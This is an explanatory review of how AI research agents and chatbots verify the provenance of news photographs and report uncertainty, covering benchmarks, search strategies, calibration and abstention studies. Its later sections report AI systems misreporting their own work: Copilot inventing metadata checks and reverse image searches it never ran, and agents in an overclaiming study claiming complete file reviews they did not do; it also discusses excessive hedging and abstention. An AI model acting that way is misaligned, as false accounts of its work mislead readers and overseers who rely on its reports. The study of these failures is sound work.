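To get enough examples, researchers first produced false captions in bulk. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how COSMOS pairs images with captions at random. Many of these pairs are easy to spot, such as a football crowd with a caption about a flood. For NewsCLIPpings, which is harder, researchers took genuine news photographs with their captions and swapped in similar pictures from other stories, producing more than 1.6 million pairs. VERITE is much smaller but uses real cases from fact-checkers. Its 338 accurate pairs and 662 misleading ones are balanced to stop a model from doing well by using only the picture or only the text.

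Detectors reached about 90% on NewsCLIPpings, but *Similarity over Factuality* (2025) showed that a program could do this without checking any facts. The program, MUSE, measures only how similar the picture, the caption and the search results are to one another. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, reports that MUSE scored 90.0% on a version of NewsCLIPpings with search results and 80.5% on VERITE.

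The shortcut works because searches for these benchmarks' pictures and captions often find the original article or a near-identical one, and its text usually matches an accurate caption much more closely than a swapped one. But in Eastmere, the true and false captions could differ only in the date, so a similarity measure would rate both as good matches. On real posts from X, MUSE scored 53.4, not much better than guessing.

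Models trained on artificial mismatches can also do badly on real ones. SNIFFER, a detector trained on NewsCLIPpings, scored 88.4% on that benchmark but 56.1% when Xiao and colleagues tested it on recent posts from X. Ni's reproduction of SNIFFER scored 74.0% on the same posts, so the size of the drop depends a lot on the setup.

### Searching by caption and searching by image

Xiao and colleagues compared the effects of giving a model different kinds of search results. They collected 2,400 posts with pictures, all from January 2024 to April 2025. The 1,200 accurate posts came from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. The 1,200 false ones had been flagged by BBC-certified journalists or by Community Notes, the system X users use to write corrections to posts. Some of the false posts had AI-made or edited pictures, some had misleading text, and others had genuine pictures from a different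 event.

Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-7B, were tested on 240 of the posts. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when it was given text from different types of Google search.

| Evidence | Accurate posts | All false posts | False posts with a genuine picture from another event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Pages found by searching for the caption | 97.5% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
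| Pages found by searching for the image | 70.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| Pages found with queries the model wrote | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

Searching for the caption made GPT-4o worse at catching miscaptioned pictures. If a caption describes a real event, the search finds reports that confirm the event, and the model may then accept that the picture shows it. For example, an agent that searched for "Eastmere flood October 2026" would find many true reports, but none about Hale's photograph.

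Image search also lowered accuracy on these posts, though by less than caption search. The percentages in the last column fit a group of 48 posts, of which GPT-4o got 45 right with no evidence, 40 with image search and 37 with caption search. The three-post difference between the searches is too small to rely on. Image search raised the model's average confidence from 77 to 85 out of 100, which is partly why Xiao and colleagues favour it for these cases. Because accuracy fell, the added confidence is a weak reason to prefer it.

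The 45 out of 48 is also misleading, because without evidence GPT-4o caught most miscaptioned pictures by calling posts false too readily. It also called about half of the accurate posts false. If half of the posts an agent checked were accurate and half had a picture from another event, GPT-4o would be right about 72% of the time with no evidence, 77% with image search and 87% with caption search, which helps mostly by confirming accurate posts.

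The last row has the worst result for research agents, which normally write their own search queries. With queries it wrote itself, GPT-4o caught only 29 of the 48 miscaptioned pictures, and its average confidence on them was 89. Xiao and colleagues found that most of these queries paraphrased the caption and that others raised doubts about the wrong thing.

The best approach used both searches, dropped unreliable websites and had the model reason in several steps. With it, GPT-4o caught 90.8% of the false posts, the same share as without evidence, but wrongly rejected only 8.3% of the accurate ones, compared with 49.2% without evidence. It did nearly as well on the other 2,160 posts, getting about 89% right. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 78.9% of those right and Qwen-VL-7B got 65.0%.

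### A harder test with ordinary users' posts

XFacta's accurate posts come from major news outlets, whose stories are easy to find with a search. Part of the 89% may therefore reflect how well GPT-4o can tell an established outlet from an account that spreads rumours. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a test without that difference. They collected 5,704 X posts that had images and Community Notes, including both posts described in the notes as accurate and posts described as misleading, and left out AI-generated and manipulated images.

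Their software prepared the evidence in advance:

1. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, rewrote each post as a clear claim and noted who, what, where, when and why.
2. It wrote search queries, which went to Google Search, while the picture went to Google Lens.
3. The software removed social media pages, which might have contained the Community Note, and websites with a poor record for accuracy.
4. A smaller model copied out the passages relevant to the claim.

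General-purpose models then judged each post from the picture, the text and these passages. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a small specialised model, TRENT, which compares the picture and the text with each other and with the evidence. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on accurate and misleading posts and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, so guessing would score about 50.

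| Model | All 557 test posts | 120 posts whose notes had at least 90% of votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| TRENT | 63.1 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | 65.4 |

These scores are poor, but some of the labels are wrong. One post joked that a speaker behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube. The test labels it as misinformation because a user had written a note treating it that way, although 185 of the 192 people who rated the note found it unhelpful. The second column is therefore probably a better guide. Many of the misleading posts may also pair a suitable picture with a factual error in the text, so the test doesn't isolate false captions.

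The general-purpose models couldn't run their own searches or open further pages, and several were the smaller, cheaper versions. A full research agent with a stronger model might do better, or it might do worse if its searches found less than Google Lens did.

Across all the posts, TRENT's score fell by 3.6 points when the pages found through text search were removed, and by only 1.4 when those found through image search were removed. On the 120 posts where raters agreed most, removing the text search results lowered the score by 2.5 points, while removing the image search results lowered it by 6.8. In that group, TRENT did almost as badly without image search as with no evidence at all, although image search had supplied only about a fifth of the passages. The group is small, but the pattern was the same in a larger group of 200 posts that includes it. A plausible reason is that raters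 agree most easily about clear-cut mistakes, such as a picture from the wrong year, which image search is good at finding.

About half of the articles in the evidence were newer than the posts, so an agent checking a fresh post wouldn't have them. When Papadopoulos and colleagues allowed only articles older than the posts, TRENT's score dropped from 63.1 to 62.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 57.2 to 54.2.

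### Missing, copied and misleading evidence

An image search can also find pages that repeat the false caption. One post in the same study claimed to show Columbia University students who had misspelt "Palestine". According to the Community Note, the building in the picture was Tabaret Hall at the University of Ottawa. The search found a partisan website, Pacific Pundit, that repeated the claim about Columbia, and TRENT classified the post as accurate.

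If ten websites had copied the claim, the agent would still have had only one source for it, as with the twelve pages about the height of the water in Eastmere. Ni designed SAFE-MR to account for such copying. The system breaks a post into separate claims, compares each one with the evidence, and groups near-identical or syndicated reports so that they don't count as independent support. It then outputs a verdict on whether the post is false and the probability that the evidence is sufficient to decide. If that probability is too low or the verdict is too uncertain, the system abstains.

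In training, Ni changed the evidence and kept the post the same. Adding an irrelevant page shouldn't change either answer. Removing the decisive page should lower only the second, because a false caption is still false, but the remaining evidence no longer proves it.

Ni tested the system on 600 posts, 200 each from NewsCLIPpings, VERITE and XFacta, under nine conditions. The comparison model had the same evidence and the same image and text encoder, but no special training on evidence. The figures measure accuracy when both systems had to answer every time.

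| Evidence | SAFE-MR | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| Half of the key evidence removed | 80.3% | 73.5% |
| Three quarters of the key evidence removed | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| No outside evidence | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Irrelevant pages added | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Convincing but unhelpful pages added | 78.5% | 69.4% |
| Unresolved contradictions added | 76.4% | 68.3% |
| Misleading pages added | 78.2% | 69.8% |

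Without outside evidence, the special training made almost no difference. It helped most when the evidence contained something distracting or misleading, which is common in real searches. None of the nine test conditions isolated copied reports, so the study doesn't show how much the grouping helps. Removing all the features that describe a source's reliability, including its independence, lowered the score under these conditions from 78.5 to 74.2.

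Abstaining also seemed to help. When SAFE-MR answered only the 80% of cases it rated most secure, 8.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13.8% when the cases were selected by ordinary confidence. But this result is a little hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Over all nine conditions, about 22 of every 100 answers were wrong. If only about 7 of the 80 answers it kept were wrong, then about 15 of the 20 it withheld must have been wrong, which is much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Misleading evidence could cause this, but someone should repeat the test before relying on the exact figures.

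SAFE-MR encodes images and text with CLIP and extracts the claims with Qwen2-VL-7B, both of which are small and old by current standards. A research agent could still copy the design by asking separately what the evidence shows and whether that evidence is enough.

### When no older copy turns up

Reverse image search had returned no web page to use as evidence for 172 (28%) of the 624 out-of-context images from fact-checking articles used in *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether news articles about similar scenes could help determine when and where an image was taken.

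Their program searches 88,859 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, published from 2010 to 2023. A language model first wrote captions for pictures that might accompany each article. The program finds the captions that best match the given picture, then reorders the articles by how well their places and dates fit. An agent can use the top articles as hints.

Tonglet and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on *New York Times* photographs, with and without the top three articles. They excluded the articles in which the photographs had appeared. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, named the exact place for 32.5% of the photographs without the articles and 35.5% with them. The share it dated exactly rose from 3.2% to 4.8%. Weaker models gained more. For example, the share of photographs for which InternVL3.5-8B named the exact place rose from 16.0% to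 33.4%.

The articles can also mislead a model. In a sample of 50 photographs, they led Qwen to correct five wrong locations but to replace six correct ones with wrong ones, although they helped over the whole test. If the agent in Eastmere searched this way, it might well find an article about the flood of October 2026 and become more confident in its mistake.

Qwen with the articles did better than COVE, a method built around reverse image search, on the 172 images without search results, but COVE did better over all 624 images. An agent should therefore try image search first and treat similar articles as a source of leads. A good estimate of the year may be enough to cast doubt on a caption, but it can't refute one the way an older copy of the image can.

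### The Tow Center's photo test

The studies above supplied models with search results, but a chatbot has to find its own. In August 2025, the Tow Center tested whether chatbots could. It gave seven models ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all showing the kind of news event that often attracts misinformation. The models were ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, ChatGPT with GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The Tow Center asked each model whether the picture was real, who took it, where and when.

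None of the photographs came with a false caption, so the test covers only the first half of the detection procedure, finding the picture and its original context. CJR reports that a fact-checker could have done this reasonably quickly by following links from a reverse image search. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) had the place, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

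Most of the models apparently described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went, rather than searching for the picture itself. Perplexity succeeded this way with a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, the only one of the ten photographs it got fully right. It noticed a Spanish number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, identified the flood, and then looked for photographers who had covered it.

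Grok identified many of the same details in the Valencia picture, as well as a person wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. It considered Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues were European. A human fact-checker would be unlikely to treat the shirt as evidence of where the picture was taken.

Even an accurate description can lead to the wrong picture. One of the photographs showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. The o4-mini-high model, with deep research on, identified it as being from the war in Ukraine. The same description fits a picture of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, but comparing pixels would have distinguished the two.

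Describing a picture can still be useful. Most of the models could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact spot. An investigator could use such clues for a picture that has no older copies online. But the models sometimes misread a clue and base their search on the mistake. Most of them recognised the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and then looked for the wrong date and photographer.

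Every model also called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high called six AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying that a thorough search had found no copy from Reuters or other agencies. Failing to find a copy was weak evidence even if the search had been thorough. Some verdicts changed depending on whether the researchers uploaded a screenshot or the downloaded file.

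When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot made up an investigation. It claimed to have read the file's metadata, run three reverse image searches, calculated the sun's position and checked American copyright records. The file was a screenshot and didn't contain the metadata Copilot claimed to have read. Copilot concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A reader who saw only the list of checks would have thought the investigation very thorough, which is another reason to have software record the checks an agent runs.

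With deep research or extended thinking turned on, the models gave more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without those functions, they were more likely to decline or express doubt. GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search and gave web addresses where the picture appeared. It didn't do this consistently, so developers shouldn't rely on the model to start the search. They can have the agent's software run one on every picture before the agent cites it.

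### False captions in the news of 2026

Chatbots were still accepting false captions a year later. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a list of mistakes that ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini had made about material circulating online. Many involved AI-made pictures, but several involved genuine footage:

| What the footage showed | What the chatbots took it for | Which ones |
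|---|---|---|
| Spanish football fans | A protest in Albania against a land sale | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok |
| A Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025 | The march of the same name in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro |
| A Gujarati community event in Blackburn | A city council meeting | Grok |
| The same event in Blackburn | A parish council meeting from 2020 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
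| A fire in Saudi Arabia | Tel Aviv | Grok |
| A fire in Glasgow | Tel Aviv | ChatGPT, Grok |

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes two opposite errors Grok made about the fire. Grok accepted a false caption on a real video of it and insisted that a real photograph of it was AI-made. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called the video old.

Full Fact asked chatbots about the same material before and after it published its fact checks. It lists more than 20 mistakes from before and only six from after, and all of ChatGPT's are from before. This suggests that a published correction helps a great deal, as one would expect if the chatbots can find it. However, the list doesn't show how many questions the chatbots answered correctly, and some chatbots may have answered without searching.

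Two of the six later mistakes concern genuine footage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made both. It still mistook the 2025 march for the 2026 one. It also still said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, when only the caption was false. An agent that made this mistake would rightly reject the caption but leave its reader thinking the fire never happened.

In 2025 Indicator reported that Full Fact had found Google's AI tools repeating false claims about miscaptioned footage, even though Full Fact had already debunked them. Chatbots may do better with false stories in text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. An agent asked about a false story can search for the words in the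 question, but one asked about a picture may have only the false caption to search for.

All of these studies tested models released before the autumn of 2026. Newer models may well do better, since Bellingcat found big improvements in geolocation that September. But recognising the place wouldn't by itself help an agent distinguish between two floods on the same street, or between one year's march and the next.

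## Reporting what remains uncertain about a source

Even after running every check it can, a research agent will often not know who took a photograph or exactly when. It should still tell the reader in its report what it established, how, and what it could not determine.

### What a provenance statement contains

A provenance statement is the sentence or short note in which an agent does this for one source. Suppose an agent finds the photograph of İstiklal Avenue in Istanbul on a travel blog, repeats Bellingcat's comparison with dated images of the street, and then calls it "a photo from 2016". The year is right, but a reader can't tell whether it comes from the caption, the file or a model's guess, and the agent has thrown away most of what it learned. An honest statement has five parts:

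| Part | For the Istanbul photograph |
|---|---|
| What the page or file gives as its date, author and subject | The caption "Istanbul, 2016", with no photographer's name |
| What the agent checked | The mural, shops and festival banners, against dated images of the same street |
| What it found | Banners of the same colours hung there in late October and early November 2016 |
| What it couldn't check | The original file and its metadata |
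| The resulting range or probability | 14 October to 10 November 2016, about 90% likely |

In a report, this could become: "The photograph was very likely (about 90%) taken between 14 October and 10 November 2016. The blog's caption gives only the year, but the festival banners match those in dated videos of the street. The original file was not available."

OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley ask for similar information in investigators' written reports, including any "gaps or uncertainties" that might affect the findings. They also recommend listing known facts, assumptions and unknowns before a search starts. An agent that has logged "2016" as an assumption taken from the caption is less likely to present the year later as something it found. The two organizations expect investigators to record how they reached relevant material, but not every search result. An agent should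 also log the searches that found nothing, because it may need to report them.

"Unverified" is a poor substitute for the fourth part. It can mean that the agent never checked, that it checked and found nothing, or that it found conflicting evidence, and a reader would respond differently to each.

An unknown author needs the same care. Suppose the agent in the Eastmere case has found the flood photograph on the insurance broker's blog but hasn't looked in a web archive. "Photo: *Eastmere Courier*" would be wrong, and "photographer unknown" would be true but unhelpful. It would be better to write, "The *Courier*'s page doesn't credit a photographer. Neither does the first copy found online, on an insurance broker's blog dated 6 November 2023. The search did not cover web archives." The last sentence is the most useful because an archived copy of the *Courier*'s page credits Ruth Hale, and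 a reader who knows that the agent didn't look there could find it in a few minutes.

For the scanned letter on the residents' website, the agent could write, "The river authority's gauge recorded a peak of 1.4 metres. A scanned letter with the authority's letterhead gives the same figure, but I found no copy on the authority's website, so the letter may not be genuine." This is better than "According to the river authority, the river peaked at 1.4 metres." If readers are unlikely to come across the letter, the agent can leave it out, since the gauge record already supports the figure.

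Most sources need only a clause of this kind. A report with a hundred citations would be unreadable if each had a five-part note, so the agent should save the full note for sources its conclusions depend on.

The wording of tool results also affects what an agent can honestly report. If an archive search returns "no captures" when two of five archives failed to respond, the agent will probably tell the reader that no archive has the page. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wordings of identical tool results. With the clear wording, agents made far fewer unsupported claims about scope, completeness and uncertainty, although their claims about provenance changed little. AI verifiers also reversed their verdicts on the same false answers when they saw the clear wording.

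### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long used standard grades to report uncertainty about their sources. NATO countries still use the Admiralty code, which grew out of British naval intelligence. It grades each report with a letter for its source and a number for its information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
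| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number. F and 6 mean there is no basis for a grade, so an F source isn't necessarily worse than an E. The scanned letter in Eastmere would be F1, because nobody knows where the website got it but the gauge record confirms its figure. The eleven copies of the news agency's report wouldn't justify grading the two-metre figure 1, because confirmation has to come from an independent source.

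The agent has to be careful about whose reliability it grades. If it graded the letter as a statement by the river authority, it would be assuming that the letter is genuine, and it would probably choose A or B. The code also has no place for a date range or the reasons for a grade.

Readers don't interpret the grades consistently either. When the psychologist Michael Samet asked US Army officers in the 1970s to turn the grades into probabilities, their answers varied widely and depended more on the number than on the letter. The code may be useful in an agent's own notes, to remind it to judge the source and the information separately. In a report for the public, "F1" would need so much explanation that the agent might as well give its reasons in plain words.

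### Probability words

US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven pairs of terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
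| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Without such a key, even experts who agree on a word can mean different things by it. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

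A key helps little unless readers see it alongside the term. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's terms on 924 people. With no key, readers' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%. Readers who had to click a link or hover over the term to see the range did little better than those with no key.

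An agent should therefore print the number beside the word, as in "very likely (about 90%)". The number is also more precise than the word. For example, the estimated probability that Hale's photograph shows the February 2020 flood is 0.8, which is exactly on the border between "likely" and "very likely". But a precise number can make the agent seem to know more than it does, so the agent should round its estimates and give the evidence for them.

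### What a failed search is worth

Agents sometimes treat a failed search as evidence that a picture is fake, as GPT-5 did with a genuine Reuters photograph from Gaza. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search would fail for a genuine photograph.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 photographs are fake, and a reverse image search finds no match for 95 of the fakes. The other five have matches because people have copied them.

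| | Searches miss 30% of genuine photographs | Searches miss 90% of genuine photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes with no match | 95 | 95 |
| Genuine photographs with no match | 270 | 810 |
| Chance that a photograph with no match is fake | 95 / 365 = 26% | 95 / 905 = 10.5% |

In the first case, the failed search raises the chance of a fake from 10% to 26%. The photograph is still probably genuine, but the agent has reason to look further. In the second case, the agent learns almost nothing from the failed search.

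The lower miss rate might apply to a press photograph that many websites have published, and the higher one to a resident's snapshot. Tonglet and colleagues tested pictures that fact-checkers had written about, and the miss rate was still 28%, so it is probably much higher for ordinary photographs.

Repeating the search with a second engine may not help much, because a photograph that nobody has put on a public page will be missing from every index. If the second engine had the same 30% miss rate and failed independently of the first, two failures would raise the chance of a fake to 53%, but this shared gap makes the second failure weaker evidence than that. The agent should report which tools it used, that they found no earlier copy, and how informative that result is for this kind of picture.

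### Scoring a date range

The Brier score can't assess a date range such as 14 October to 10 November, because it needs a single claim that turns out true or false. The interval score can. If *l* and *u* are the ends of the range and *d* is the number of days by which the true date falls outside it (zero if it falls inside), then

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × *d*,

where *α* is the share of ranges that should miss. For a 90% range *α* is 0.1, so each day outside costs 20 points. Lower scores are better.

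| 90% range for the Istanbul photograph | True date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October to 10 November 2016 | Inside the range | 23 |
| 14 October to 10 November 2016 | Inside the range | 27 |
| 18 October to 10 November 2016 | 15 October 2016 | 23 + 20 × 3 = 83 |
| A range one day wide | Ten days outside the range | 1 + 20 × 10 = 201 |
| 1 January to 31 December 2016 | Inside the range | 365 |

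A correct 23-day range scores much better than a one-day range that misses the true date by ten days. Starting the range on 14 October instead of 18 October worsens the score by four points if the extra days weren't needed, but improves it by 56 if the true date was 15 October.

Moving one end of a range outwards by a day always loses the agent one point and saves it 20 if the true date lies beyond that day, so the move improves the expected score whenever the chance of that is more than 5%. The agent therefore gets the best expected score by giving its honest 90% range, which leaves a 5% chance that the true date lies beyond each end.

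The whole-year range in the last row is correct, but it scores worse than the one-day range that misses. That would be harsh for some questions. If a reader only wants to know whether the photograph is older than 2018, "2016" is a good answer. Developers should also average the score over many sources, because one range can miss through bad luck.

### How well models know when they are right

An agent's probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right. Researchers usually test this by prompting a model for a confidence level with each answer, grouping answers with similar confidence, and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The calibration error is the average gap across the groups.

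In 2025, models with web search were poor at judging how likely their answers were to be correct. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a test of web browsing in Chinese, reports calibration errors of 39 to 65 percentage points for six AI search products that answered between 7.6% and 26.0% of the questions correctly. In *BrowseConf* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence, and no other model did better in that range. Stated confidence was still somewhat useful, because accuracy was close to zero when the models stated less than 70% and more than twice their average when they stated over 95%.

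Browsing tests are deliberately hard, which makes overconfidence likely, but models can be underconfident on easier questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 80.5% confidence on average in answers that only had to fall within 20 years of the truth, and 92.0% of those answers were right. The models didn't adjust their confidence enough for each question's difficulty, so a developer can't correct this miscalibration by subtracting the same amount from every estimate.

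Newer models vary a lot in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of this, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini answered more questions correctly (82.7% against 76.0%), while Claude had the lower calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% confidence every time.

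The most recent test of this kind on frontier models used folders of documents instead of the web. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 finance questions, three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with many irrelevant ones added. GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy with only the relevant documents and was 4.6 percentage points too high with the irrelevant ones added.

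With the cluttered folder, the six models together gave at least 80% confidence to 72% of their wrong answers. This figure is probably too high, because the grading program rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A provisional re-scoring lowered it to about 50%. No model declined to answer, but the test prompted them for an answer every time and didn't reward abstaining.

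Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of their 1,188 questions had no good answer because the answer was unknown, the question had a false premise, or the question lacked a necessary detail. For instance, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. An agent that has to name the photographer of an uncredited picture must similarly choose between declining and guessing.

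Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The 54.7% seems slightly too high, since the nine models' scores average 53.6%.) Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, so search did little harm to most of them. The bigger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search.

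Models abstained more often when the search results showed that the question had no answer. An agent trying to find out who took a picture will rarely see such results, because web pages seldom mention that the photographer is unknown.

### Whether more research makes models overconfident

Searching can make a model surer of a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a search tool, and with extra training in using that tool. On questions that all three versions got wrong, average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 90% with search and 95% after the training in one set of factual questions, and from 86% to 91% and 97% in another.

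When the tool ran code for mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell instead. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives clear feedback when something fails, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

Longer research seems to have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 searches per question. Its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its rate of correct abstention kept falling. The deep research version of o4-mini abstained less often than the ordinary one. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning without extra searching also made models more confident in wrong answers. Calibration error on such questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

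The effect of extra research on overconfidence may be smaller in frontier models. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol made 18.4 tool calls per question with the cluttered folder, compared with 5.8 with the clean one, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in its most confident answers grew only from 15.6 to 17.0 points. For Fable 5, calls more than doubled and the gap grew by about five points. Some of that growth must be due to the harder search task, so the extra tool calls may have had even less effect. More research probably makes models somewhat more overconfident, but the clearest evidence comes from a very small model.

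Until a developer has checked an agent's estimates against known answers, it is safer to treat its stated confidence as a ranking than as a probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after finding that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. An agent can use the ranking to decide which sources to recheck. It should base the probabilities it reports, where possible, on evidence a reader can inspect, such as date limits and the miss rate of a search.

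### When hedging hides what is known

Adding "the date and origin of this source could not be independently confirmed" to every citation would be an almost useless way to correct an overconfident agent. The warning would nearly always be defensible, but it wouldn't help readers tell the doubtful sources from the sound ones.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states its average accuracy as its confidence. If GPT-5.6-sol had stated 82% confidence in every answer in Sánchez's test, its calibration error would have been about zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

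Abstaining too often does similar harm. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a program that made an agent decline to answer after warning signs such as repeated tool errors. With GPT-4o-mini, the program withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so most of the drop came from answering less often.

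The program looked worse under a stricter grading method. It had withheld answers on 186 of the tasks this method could grade, and the model without the program had answered 100 of those wrong. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The model is old and its answers vary between runs, so the exact numbers matter little, but they show why a low error rate isn't enough to justify an agent's abstentions. Developers should compare those abstentions with random ones at the same rate.

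Hedging can also hide a firm conclusion. Once the agent has found the broker's copy from 2023, it can rule out that the photograph shows the flood of October 2026. "The date of this photograph could not be verified" would leave that out. The agent should first write that the photograph is older than the 2026 flood, then that it hasn't established the photographer or the exact day. Ni warns that a system that waits for every detail will abstain in cases it could have settled.

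Deciding when the evidence is sufficient still requires judgement. Two people independently reviewed 600 of Ni's cases and disagreed in 108 of them about whether the evidence was sufficient. If an agent describes its evidence, readers can apply their own standard.

In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that trust fell only slightly when a text disclosed uncertainty, and mostly when it did so in words rather than numbers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). Some writers hedge vaguely because they fear losing readers' trust if they state their doubts exactly, but these results give little reason for that fear.

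### Claiming a check that never happened

If an agent writes "three reverse image searches found no earlier copy" after running none, it has made a false statement about its own work, as Copilot did with the photograph from Myanmar. This is different from stating 95% confidence and turning out to be wrong, where the agent may have misjudged the evidence. The statement about the searches is false even if the agent's probability is well calibrated or no earlier copy exists, and adding "probably" to the conclusion doesn't correct it.

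*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents make such claims. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

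Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the reader in one of these two ways in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 96%, the highest. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents, as many deep research systems do, increased the number of complete reviews, but agents still usually didn't disclose the incomplete ones.

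Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and none of the tasks involved checking sources on the web. The percentages may therefore not apply to provenance statements. Still, "no web archive has an earlier copy" is the same kind of claim as "I reviewed all the files", and an agent may likewise make it without searching, because writing the sentence takes much less work.

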